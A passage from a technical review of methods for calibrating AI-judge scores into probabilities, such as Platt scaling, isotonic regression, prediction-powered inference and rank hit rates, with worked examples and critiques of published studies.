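The $s^2$ terms cancel, leaving a straight line with $a = (\mu_1-\mu_0)/v = 0.8$ and $b=-5.6$. An answer that scores 5 has a 17% chance of being correct, one that scores 7 has a 50% chance, and one that scores 9 has 83%. If the scores of correct and wrong answers had different variances, the squared terms would remain and Platt's map would be only an approximation.

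When the judge gives probabilities, developers usually convert them to log-odds before fitting. Then $a=1$ and $b=0$ leave the probabilities unchanged. A slope $a$ below 1 corrects overconfidence, and $b$ corrects a judge that is too generous or too harsh overall.

Like the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic map has no finite fit when the data are perfectly separated. If every correct answer in the calibration set scores higher than every wrong one, a steeper slope always fits better. Platt avoided this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With $N_+$ correct and $N_-$ wrong answers, 1 becomes $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ and 0 becomes $1/(N_-+2)$. With ten correct answers, for example, 1 becomes 0.92.

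### Temperature scaling and beta calibration

Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant $T$, is Platt's map with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$. It leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it never changes the predicted winner. It is a poor choice for a judge that gives every answer more than a 50% chance of being correct when only 30% are, because no temperature can bring those probabilities below 0.5.

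For pairs, though, the missing intercept is an advantage. Which answer we call A is arbitrary. If swapping the names turns a margin of 2 into −2, it should also turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.2, and the logistic map does this only when $b=0$. A clearly nonzero intercept on pairwise data therefore means that something depends on the naming. The cause might be the judge's position bias or the way someone coded the labels.

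Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced in 2017, has three parameters. It turns the judge's probability $p$ into

$$q(p) = \sigma\bigl(a \ln p + b \ln(1-p) + c\bigr)$$

Setting $b=-a$ recovers Platt's map on the log-odds. Otherwise, $a$ mostly controls the correction for small probabilities and $b$ the correction for large ones. With $a=1$, $b=-0.5$ and $c=0$, a stated probability of 0.99 falls to 0.91, while 0.01 stays at 0.01. A developer might need this for a judge that identifies bad answers reliably but is overconfident when it rates an answer as good.

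### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the formula altogether. It looks for the probabilities that come closest to the labels in squared error, with the single condition that they never fall as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds them:

1. Sort the items by score and give each its own outcome, 0 or 1, as a first value.
2. Find two neighbouring values where the lower-scored item has the higher value. Merge them into a block and give the block its average outcome.
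3. Repeat, treating each block as a unit, until no value is higher than the next.

Suppose six answers score 1 to 6, and their outcomes in that order are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the algorithm merges them into a block with their average value, ½. That is still higher than the fourth outcome, so the algorithm adds the fourth to the block, and the average becomes ⅓. The values are now 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1, which never decrease, so the algorithm stops.

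| Score | Outcome | Isotonic | Isotonic, smoothed | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The isotonic map now gives an answer scoring 1 a 0% chance of being correct, based on one answer, and an answer scoring 5 a 100% chance, based on two. If the true chance for a score of 5 were 80%, two answers with that score would still both be correct 64% of the time. One new correct answer with a score of 1 would make the log loss infinite.

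A larger calibration set doesn't fully fix this. Even with thousands of labels, the fitted probability at the top is exactly 1 whenever the highest-scoring answer is correct. One simple remedy is to add an imaginary correct answer and an imaginary wrong answer to each block, which gives the smoothed column. Another is to group the items before fitting. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) does this in its tests on AI judges, putting the scores into bins of at least ten. Judges that use only a few round numbers do some of this grouping by accident, because items with the same score must get the same fitted probability.

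Evaluating the isotonic map on its own calibration set also makes it look better than it is. Its Brier score on the six answers is 0.11, compared with 0.20 for Platt's map. Each block's value equals the share of correct answers in that block, so the map's calibration error on these answers is zero by construction. Testing whether the map works requires labels that were not used to fit it.

Isotonic regression needs only an order from the judge. In *Predicting Accurate Probabilities with a Ranking Loss* (2012), Menon, Jiang and colleagues trained a model only to rank positive cases above negative ones, then used isotonic regression to turn its scores into class probabilities. This combination can represent more relationships than logistic regression because it doesn't assume a particular curve between score and probability. An AI judge's ranking can therefore be turned into probabilities with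 enough labels, even if the original scores are lost. But all the items have to be in one common order, because ranking first among bad answers isn't equivalent to ranking first among good ones.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had three AI judges score diagnoses for patients at a South African hospital. They used isotonic regression to align those scores with 330 evaluations by specialist panels, and reported the results with and without the correction. Their target was a score from 1 to 5 rather than a probability, but isotonic regression works the same way for both.

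### How much a few labels can fix

The reward model ArmoRM produced scores that were informative but poor as probabilities when van der Laan and van der Laan tested it on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When they sorted the scores into twelve bins, the share of correct cases rose from 0.078 in the lowest bin to 0.920 in the highest. But used as probabilities, the scores had a squared error of 0.468, while stating 0.5 every time would have given 0.25. After they fitted Platt's map to 100 labels, the error on the remaining cases fell to 0.202.

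Most of that improvement came from repairing the scale. The drop from 0.468 to 0.25 only makes ArmoRM as good as a constant prediction, and its scores account for the remaining 0.048.

Other maps give similar benefits. Subasic and colleagues, who calibrated AI judges to human ratings on a five-point scale, compared 17 methods and found that 14 were significantly better than the raw judge. The typical rank correlation with the human ratings didn't change. Fitting the methods to all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. Stopping after 200 labels typically left the error 5% to 6% above the best level reached in the same run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above.

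The error depended more on the task than on the method. On BiGGen Bench, where the grading instructions change from item to item, every method had higher error than was normal on the other datasets. If a score of 4 means different things under different instructions, a single map has to average over those meanings.

Quantile matching, the best-ranked method in this comparison, doesn't produce a calibrated probability. It maps each judge score to the human rating at the same percentile, so the judge's top 10% of scores become the top 10% of human ratings. This reproduces the overall distribution of human ratings, but it would do so equally well for a judge that scored at random, because it doesn't use the pairing between judge scores and human ratings.

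### When flexible maps overtake simple ones

A simple map, such as a logistic curve, makes good use of few labels but eventually stops improving. In theory, the squared error in estimating a logistic curve shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove a slower rate of $1/n^{2/3}$ for isotonic regression. Eight times as many labels would therefore cut the squared estimation error to an eighth for the logistic map and to a quarter for the isotonic map. However, the logistic map converges to the best logistic curve, which may still be the wrong shape, while the isotonic map converges to the best increasing curve of any shape.

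*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that, for ordinary classifiers, isotonic regression overfitted small calibration sets but did at least as well as Platt's map when the sets had about 1,000 cases or more.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared two corrections for AI judges, a straight line and a neural network that can learn almost any smooth curve. The reference scores were GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the judge by adding noise and several biases to those ratings, including a bend that no straight line can remove. Both methods predicted ratings rather than probabilities, but the trade-off is the same.

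| Correction | Labels | Average error per item | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the best choice switches somewhere between 100 and 1,500 labels. The evidence for the lower end is weak. The neural network already had the smaller error per item with 100 labels, so the switch appears only in how well the corrected scores match the reference distribution. That comparison comes from a single run, in which the mismatch with 100 labels was 0.031 for the straight line and 0.058 for the neural network. When Morandi repeated the straight-line fit 50 times with new noise and new splits of the data, its average mismatch with 100 labels was 0.060, about the same as the neural network's, so the 0.031 may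 have been luck. In the repetitions, too, the straight line gained almost nothing from the extra 1,400 labels.

A sensible default is to fit temperature scaling for pairs or Platt's map for single answers, then plot the observed shares against the fitted probabilities. More labels and a more flexible map are worthwhile if the points bend away from the diagonal in a consistent pattern, but extra labels would help very little if the points scatter around it.

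### Calibration cannot add discrimination

The best possible map gives each score its true share of positive cases, $f^*(s) = P(Y=1 \mid s)$. Its expected Brier score is

$$\pi(1-\pi) - \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f^*(s)\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the overall share of positive cases. The first term is the score of a constant forecast. The second is how much the true share varies from one score to another, and no map can increase it. If correct and wrong answers get the same scores equally often, the variance is zero and the best map is a constant.

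Isotonic regression can't put a correct answer above a wrong one that the judge scored higher, but it can raise AUROC by creating ties. In the six-answer example, AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.89 after fitting because the map turned two wrongly ordered pairs into ties, and it used the labels of those same answers to do so.

When AI models judge research proposals, there is little signal to calibrate. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), AI models compared 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

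If a judge is right on 60% of such pairs and its confidence doesn't show which ones, the best map gives every verdict a 0.60 chance of being right. If the judge does no better than chance, the map gives every verdict a 0.50 chance, which doesn't help in choosing a proposal.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even the best original result is at the edge of what luck could explain. If a judge scores slightly below 50%, Platt's map might fit a negative slope, which would reverse the judge's verdicts. Such a score is not a good reason to reverse them, and the reversal would probably fail on new pairs.

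Calibration can still make a weak judge look much more like a strong one if they differ mainly in the scale of their scores. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, calibration closed 84% of the gap in error between the small model GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 rating points. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved more but remained 0.324 points behind GPT-5.

### Labels that all point one way

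A calibration set can also make a useless map look excellent. Suppose a developer stores every pair with the better answer first, so every label is 1. A map that ignores the judge and always returns 0.999 will get every test pair right, with a log loss of 0.001.

Something like this may have happened in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), a study of how to combine many judges. Li calibrated the votes of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks, fitting on half of the pairs and testing on the other half. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs. After beta calibration of the same votes, accuracy was 100% and log loss was close to zero.

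That is very hard to explain as better calibration. An increasing map of the vote share can change accuracy only by moving the cutoff away from 50%. With balanced labels, a different cutoff would correct some pairs and misclassify others that were right. Accuracy could reach 100% only if the vote share separated the two kinds of pair perfectly.

Two other results support this. On RewardBench 2, temperature scaling left the accuracy at 84.2%, while Platt's map raised it to 98.8%. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt's map has an intercept, which lets it favour one label regardless of the votes. Isotonic regression had a test loss of 0.001 on every benchmark, which is the loss from giving the correct label a probability of 0.999 every time, the highest value that Li allowed. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting should make results on test pairs worse rather than almost perfect.

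The likely explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value, though Li doesn't report how they were split. Until someone checks, the study's figures aren't good evidence that calibration works this well, that about 30 labels are enough, or that developers should keep their weak judges.

Li's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those labels. If the exact probabilities are known, an extra judge can't make the best possible forecast worse, since the forecaster can ignore it. A judge that is reliably right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the forecaster can reverse its verdicts. But in practice the developer has to estimate each judge's reliability from a limited number of labels, and those estimates can be wrong.

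As an easy precaution, the developer should decide at random, before fitting, which answer in each pair to call A, and recode the scores and labels to match. About half of the labels should then be 1. Reporting the log loss of a constant forecast next to the map's also helps. For single answers, the labels don't have to be balanced, but a calibration set with 495 correct answers and five wrong ones contains very little information about wrong answers.

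### Using a judge to save labels

Sometimes the developer needs only an average, such as how often people prefer one system to another. Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's scores on many cases with human labels on a few. If $\hat{y}$ is the judge's prediction, $N$ the number of unlabelled cases and $n$ the number of labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \hat{y}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \bigl(y_i - \lambda \hat{y}_i\bigr)$$

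The first part is the judge's average, and the second corrects it using cases with known answers. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the judge gives system A a win rate of 70% on 10,000 unlabelled comparisons. On 100 comparisons with human votes, A's win rate is 71% according to the judge and 62% according to the votes. The correction is −9 points, so the estimate is 61%.

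For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. With unlimited unlabelled cases and the best $\lambda$, its variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of an estimate from the labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the labels. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of labels needed by 9%, 0.5 reduces it by 25%, and 0.71 reduces it by half.

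The gains from real judges have been modest. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested public reward models and other automatic judges on human preferences and on correctness. Using the judges with linear calibration reduced the squared error of the estimated averages by about 2.5% for human preferences and 10% for correctness, compared with using the labels alone. Without calibration, the standard version with $\lambda=1$ and 100 labels had about 350 times the squared error of the labels alone on human preferences. Its estimates were unbiased, but some reward models' scores range so widely that they made the estimates very noisy.

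*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied the method to search results. With 30 labelled queries, the standard error of the estimated share of relevant results was 4.45 percentage points. Adding judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet on 300 more queries reduced it to 3.45. With 60,000 more queries, it was 4.45 again. Extra unlabelled queries shouldn't make the estimate less precise, so part of this difference is probably noise in the experiment.

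The same idea works for leaderboards. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combined a few human comparisons with many made by AI judges to give each system a range of possible ranks. Given enough data, the ranges contain the whole human ranking with a probability the developer chooses. Ranges based on the judges alone were often inconsistent with the human ranking.

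### The limit on label savings

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that no method of correcting a judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. They found even smaller reductions in practice.

An example shows where the ceiling comes from. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case for the developer, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. The squared correlation between verdicts and labels is then 0.44, so using the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, the squared correlation is 0.20 and the saving is 20%. The system makes so few mistakes that the judge's errors are as common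 as the system's. This is the usual situation when a developer evaluates a new model that is better than any available judge.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a much larger saving. They compared five AI systems on 4,961 prompts, using reference labels from GPT-5 instead of people. They labelled 5% of one system's answers, fitted an isotonic map from a cheaper judge's scores to those labels, and applied it to all five systems. This ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost.

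The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. A GPT-5 label cost 16 times as much as a judge score, so labelling every answer from five systems would cost as much as 80 judge scores per prompt. Scoring every answer with the judge and labelling 5% of one system's answers costs as much as 5.8, which matches the reported saving. Labelling a small random sample of each system's answers would also be far cheaper than labelling everything, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's limit is relative to that alternative. Landesberg and Narayan also save labels by assuming that a map fitted to one system's answers works for the others.

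### When the cases change

A calibration map describes the cases in its calibration set. Using it on new cases requires assumptions that often fail. As Morandi points out, the developer has to assume that the new cases come from the same population as the calibration set and that neither the judge nor the human raters have changed.

The share of correct answers may change after the map is fitted. Take the earlier example, in which correct answers score 8 on average and wrong ones score 6. If only 20% of a new batch is correct but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, the slope is still right and the intercept is too high by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. An answer that scores 9 then has a 55% chance of being correct, but the old map gives 83%. In a benchmark built from one right and one wrong answer per question, exactly half the answers are correct, so a map fitted to single answers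 from it will usually need its intercept corrected.

A change in difficulty is harder to fix because it can change how often answers with a given score are correct. Suppose answers that score 8 are correct 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. If three quarters of the calibration questions are easy, the map will give a score of 8 a probability of 0.80. If only a quarter of the new questions are easy, the share of these answers that are correct is 0.60, even though the judge hasn't changed. The map was also wrong for each type of question from the start, but the errors cancelled out across the calibration set. Fitting a separate map for each type solves both problems if the developer can tell the types apart.

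The source of the items can matter too. JEV's best temperatures, for example, differed widely between benchmarks. How items are selected for labelling can also matter. Bassett and colleagues chose 161 of the 300 cases in their hospital study because the AI diagnoses disagreed most with those of the ward doctors. Their main results held in both these cases and the more randomly chosen ones, but a map fitted mostly to disputed cases could easily be wrong for routine ones.

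The direct test is to label a small random sample of the new cases and average the difference between the label and the map's prediction. Landesberg and Narayan did this for every system in their comparison. The map passed for three of the systems, including a near copy of the original and one that used a different prompt. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on average. When the map fails, they recommend either fitting a new one or making no claim about the system's absolute quality.

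An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If individual outcomes differ from the predictions by about 0.45, as they did for ArmoRM after calibration, a developer can estimate the average difference to within about ±0.12 with 50 labels, or about ±0.05 with about 300. The average difference can also be zero when the map is too high for some scores and too low for others, so a developer who plans to act only on answers above 0.9 should collect most of the new labels in that range.

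## Hit rates by rank position

A calibration map usually takes a score as input, but it can use rank instead when a judge returns only an order. The developer collects past ranked lists with known answers and counts how often the item at each rank was correct. If the top item was correct in 55% of past lists, the top item in the next list gets a 55% chance of being correct. This method doesn't need scores, repeated verdicts or a model of the judge's errors. The Plackett–Luce model can also give a probability for each rank, but it predicts how the judge will rank the items, not which item is correct.

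### A worked example

Suppose a judge has ranked 200 lists of five answers, and each list contains exactly one correct answer. These numbers are invented.

| Rank | Lists with the correct answer here | Hit rate | Smoothed | Ranks 4 and 5 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.541 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.22 | 0.220 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.122 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
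| 5 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.063 | 0.055 |

The rates add up to one because every list has its correct answer at some rank. The 95% interval is 0.48 to 0.62 for rank 1 and 0.03 to 0.09 for rank 4. These are Wilson intervals, which work well even when a rate is close to 0 or 1. So 200 lists are enough to show that the top answer is right about half the time, but the true rate at rank 4 could be half the estimate or almost double it.

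With fewer lists, even the hit rate for the first position is uncertain. *Aletheia* (2026), a test of a diagnosis system for clinics without reliable internet access, reports that the system's first suggestion was correct in 8 of 10 cases, with an interval of 49.0% to 94.3%. The correct diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in all ten cases, but the interval for that rate extends down to 72.2%.

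The smoothed column adds one imaginary list for each rank, in which that rank is correct, so rank 1 gets 111/205. This barely changes the estimates with 200 lists, but with only ten, a rank that has never been correct gets a probability of 1/15 instead of zero.

In the example, rank 5 has a slightly higher hit rate than rank 4, probably by chance. If the developer assumes that hit rates never rise further down the ranking, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges the two ranks and gives each a rate of 22/400, or 0.055. A large rise that persists in new data would be worth investigating instead. For example, the judge might put answers it can't parse at the bottom, including some correct ones.

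Suppose the developer pays a person to check the top two answers in each list. That person will find the correct answer in 0.55 + 0.22 = 0.77 of lists. We can add the rates because the two answers are never both correct. If the person checks the top answer first and finds it wrong, the second answer's chance of being correct rises from 0.22 to 0.49, because it was correct in 44 of the 90 lists where the top answer was wrong.

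### Reading hit rates from published results

Many papers report top-$k$ accuracy, the share of lists with a correct item among the first $k$. If each list has at most one correct item, these figures already contain the hit rates. Writing $T_k$ for top-$k$ accuracy, with $T_0=0$, the hit rate at rank $k$ is

$$h_k = T_k - T_{k-1}$$

The rate for rank 2, for instance, is top-2 accuracy minus top-1 accuracy.

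In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 100 written eye cases and had each model rank five possible diagnoses per case. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the lists with answers written by experts. Averaging the published accuracies for the three groups of models, the correct diagnosis was first in 86.8% of lists, second in 3.9%, third in 1.8%, fourth in 1.2% and fifth in 0.9%. The remaining 5.4% of lists did not include it.

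The second diagnosis was correct in 3.9% of all cases, but in about 30% of the cases where the first was wrong. The rates also depend on the grader. When o4-mini graded the same lists, the average rank-1 rate was 83.9%.

Published figures sometimes skip a rank. *SieveFL* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2026) tested a system that looks for the faulty method (a named block of code) behind a failed software test. A language model examines each candidate method separately and then ranks the suspicious ones. Out of 395 bugs, the system put a faulty method first for 165, in the top three for 190 and in the top five for 196. The rank-1 rate is 41.8%. Ranks 2 and 3 together add 6.3%, and ranks 4 and 5 add 1.5%, but the totals don't show how much each rank in a pair contributed.

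### Lists with no correct item, or several

SieveFL's top five contained no faulty method for about half of the bugs, counting 12 unfinished runs as misses. When some lists have no correct item, the hit rates add up to less than one. It is then better to estimate the share of lists that contain a correct item separately from the hit rates within those lists, because the two can change for different reasons.

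The published counts allow a rough version of this, using the top five as the list:

| Bugs | Faulty method first | Faulty method in top five | First, if in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 395 | 41.8% | 49.6% | 84% |
| Lang, 65 bugs | 60.0% | 64.6% | 93% |
| Closure, 133 bugs | 22.6% | 31.6% | 71% |

The rank-1 rate is 2.7 times as high for Lang as for Closure, two of the six software projects in the test. Most of this difference arises because a faulty method reaches the top five twice as often for Lang. When one does reach the top five, the rates of ranking it first are much closer. The overall rate of 41.8% is off by almost 20 points for both Lang and Closure.

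When a list can have several correct items, subtracting top-$k$ accuracies no longer gives the hit rate. Suppose 100 lists each have two correct answers. The top answer is correct in 70 lists, the second in 60, and both in 45. Top-2 accuracy is 85% (70 + 60 − 45). Subtracting top-1 accuracy leaves 15%, which is how often the first correct answer appears at rank 2, but the answer at rank 2 is correct 60% of the time. Farzandway and Ghassemi count a success when at least one faulty method is in the top $k$, so their figures also describe where the first correct item appears.

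Lists of sampled answers to one question often contain several correct ones, and studies may select these lists deliberately. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) describes a reranking test on 713 pools of eight sampled solutions, where each pool had some correct solutions but fewer than half were correct. A judge that ranks at random has an expected hit rate equal to the share of correct solutions in the pool. Hit rates from such a test would therefore probably underestimate those for easier questions, where most of the samples are correct.

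### When new lists differ from the old ones

Hit rates carry over to new lists only if those lists resemble the old ones in length, candidate quality and difficulty. A longer list can lower the hit rate for first place even if the judge and the correct answer stay the same. Under the Plackett–Luce model, for example, a correct answer with a worth of 4 comes first 50% of the time against four wrong answers with a worth of 1 each, but only 17% of the time against nineteen such answers.

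Hit rates also depend on the information available about a case. The system in *RareLens* (2026) put the correct rare disease in its top five for 79.6% of cases at the first visit and 96.1% at the follow-up, when laboratory and imaging results were available. The source of the test cases can also change the hit rate. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o data had a rank-1 rate of 63.88% on a GPT-4o test set and 28.45% on a Claude test set.

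Candidate quality causes a subtler problem, because a middling item can top a weak list. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidating Ranking and Relevance Predictions of Large Language Models through Post-Processing*, illustrate it with search results. A language model compares every pair of documents in a list, and each document gets a point for a win and half a point for a tie. In their example, people have graded each document's relevance from 0 to 3:

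| List | Rank | Relevance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 (tied) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak | 2 (tied) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Strong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A document with a relevance of 1 gets 2 points in the weak list and none in the strong one. If a document needs a relevance of at least 2 to be useful, the rank-1 hit rate over these two lists is 50%. That figure is too high for the weak list and too low for the strong one. The second document in the strong list is also better than the first in the weak list, but hit rates that fall with rank will always give it a lower value.

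Like a calibration map, the average is accurate only while the mix of cases stays the same. If 90% of new lists are like the weak one, the rank-1 rate drops to 10%, and the rankings alone don't show the change.

### Using more than the rank

One fix is to group the past lists by something else the developer can observe, such as the number of candidates, the margin between the top two items, or how often the same item stays on top when the judge ranks the list again, and then calculate hit rates for each group. These rates are less precise because each group contains fewer lists. Splitting 200 lists into four equal groups widens the interval around a rank-1 rate of 0.55 from about ±0.07 to ±0.13. With many variables, it is better to fit a logistic map that takes the rank and the other variables as inputs.

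Margin and agreement don't always help. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two small language models rank lists of 20 items, each with one item that the user had chosen. Llama-3.1-8B put this item in the top ten between 54.6% and 69.7% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for random ordering. The researchers then checked whether various warning signs could identify the lists where the model had missed.

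For Llama, a small margin between the two most probable items predicted failed lists with an AUROC of 0.519, where 0.5 is chance, and disagreement between five repeated rankings scored 0.533. For Qwen3-8B the scores were 0.432 and 0.381, so disagreement was more common in the lists that succeeded. Llama's best signal was a low total probability on its own top ten, at 0.628, but this also fell below 0.5 for Qwen.

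These models often barely ranked the candidates. In 46.1% of the lists, Llama returned them in their original order or in reverse. The results are therefore a poor guide to stronger judges, but they show that a developer should test these signals on each judge before relying on them.

Agreement can also be high when the answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which language models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the runs, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs. Treating 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right would therefore be badly overconfident. Counting how often the majority answer was right in the high-agreement runs gives the correct figure of 52%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the study measured agreement between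 answers, not rankings, but agreement between rankings can be misread in the same way.

Another repair combines the ranking with separate ratings. Yan, Qin and colleagues ask the language model whether each document answers the query and use its probability of "Yes" as the rating. They change these ratings only as much as needed to match the order from the pairwise comparisons. If documents A, B and C are rated 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, but the comparisons rank them in the order A, B, C, the adjusted ratings are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2.

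On the TREC-DL 2019 search test, this method kept almost all of the pairwise method's advantage in ranking. Its calibration error, measured as the distance from human relevance grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.108, compared with 0.345 for the pairwise points and 0.117 for the unadjusted ratings. The method needs no human labels, so it can't fix ratings that are wrong overall. When Yan, Qin and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with a simple keyword-matching score on the 2020 version of the test, the error rose from 0.087 to 0.294.

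### Anchor items

A developer can also add an item of known quality to every list. This anchor helps distinguish a good item at the top of a strong list from a middling one at the top of a weak list. In another invented example, the developer had added a borderline acceptable answer to each of 200 past lists, and the best-ranked of the other answers was acceptable in 110 of them (55%). That answer ranked above the anchor in 140 lists and was acceptable in 98 of those (70%). It ranked below the anchor in the other 60 and was acceptable in only 12 (20%). The developer can then replace the single rate of 55% with 70% for answers that beat the anchor and 20% for those that don't.

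An anchor near the decision threshold is usually the most useful, since one that always comes first or last adds no information. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in rankings of 22 AI systems made by comparing each with a single anchor system. The strongest system, o3, beat every other system on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparisons on those prompts couldn't separate its opponents. Using o3 as the anchor gave a Kendall correlation of 0.818 with the ranking from all pairwise comparisons, while the mid-level Gemma 3 27B gave 0.957.

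Adding an anchor makes the list longer and may change how the judge orders the other items, so the developer should measure the hit rates with the anchor in place.

Anchors are awkward when every list answers a different question, because each question then needs its own anchor of the same known quality. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use shared criteria instead. A judge first ranks the documents for each search query, which gives every document a Bradley–Terry strength within its own list. It then answers five yes/no questions about each document, from whether the topic is relevant to whether the treatment is thorough. Because the questions are the same for every query, they can do the job of anchors. The probability that document $i$ in list $q$ passes criterion $c$ is

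$$P = \sigma\bigl(a_c\,(s_q\theta_i + t_q - d_c)\bigr)$$

Here $d_c$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_c$ is how sharply it separates documents. Both are the same for every list. The shift $t_q$ moves a whole list up or down, and $s_q$ stretches or shrinks its gaps.

For the criterion "directly answers the question", the fitted values were $a_c=1.16$ and $d_c=0.71$. Suppose the top documents in two lists both have a strength of 1, and $s_q$ is 1 for both lists. If the weak list has a shift of −2 and the strong list a shift of 1, the top document has a 12% chance of passing in the weak list and an 82% chance in the strong list.

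When Schmidt and colleagues used this model to predict the judge's own yes/no answers, the calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.371 for strengths that ignored the differences between lists. This result shows only that the judge's rankings and answers are consistent with each other. They also collected 7,080 grades from people who hadn't seen the judge's scores. The correlation between a list's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795, and the calibration error against human grades of "useful" or better was 0.054.

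### Should confidence in a rank be a probability?

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EviRank* that confidence in a rank position should be a "position reliability score", not a probability of being correct. They study lists of 20 recommended items, only one of which the user chose next. Their main reasons are that one correct item per list gives too few positive cases to measure accuracy in bins, and that correct placement matters more near the top of the list than near the bottom.

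A single list has few positive cases, but hit rates combine many lists. MovieLens, one of their datasets, has 6,040 users. If each user supplies one list, every rank has 6,040 outcomes, and a hit rate of 5% has a 95% interval of about ±0.5 percentage points. Positive cases would become scarce only if the developer also split each rank into many narrow bands of confidence.

Errors near the top of a ranking usually do more harm, but that is separate from how likely an item is to be correct. A developer can account for the harm when deciding what to do. If one number combines probability with importance, a low value could mean either that the item is probably wrong or that its position doesn't matter much.

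EviRank trains its confidence at the true item's position $p$ towards $1/\log_2(p+1)$, the weight that NDCG, a common ranking measure, gives to that position. The target is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.39 at rank 5 and 0.23 at rank 20. These values are fixed in advance, so confidence that copied them would fit the target perfectly whether the ranker was excellent or random. Over 20 positions they add up to about 7, whereas the probabilities of a single true item being at each position must add up to 1. Yan, Xu and colleagues say they don't claim to produce calibrated probabilities.

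Their experiments test the confidence only with measures of order, so they can't show that its size is meaningful either. In the recommendation results on MovieLens, extending the list from the top 5 to the top 20 raises recall (the share of lists in which the true item appears) by 0.124 and NDCG by 0.178. With one true item per list, an item at rank 6 or lower adds at most 0.356 to that list's NDCG, so the average could rise by at most 0.124 × 0.356 = 0.044. Either some lists had several true items or the figures are wrong, so reliable hit rates can't be recovered from them.

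EviRank makes a good case against giving a whole list one confidence score. Two lists can both have an overall confidence of 75% when one is uncertain at the top and the other only at the bottom. Hit rates by rank already show this difference. Recommendation data are also limited because they record only the item the user chose next, when the user might have liked several. A hit rate of 0.30 at rank 1 is a valid estimate of the chance that the user picks that item next, but it probably underestimates the chance that the user would like it.

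## How closely judge-derived ratings match the spacing of human ratings

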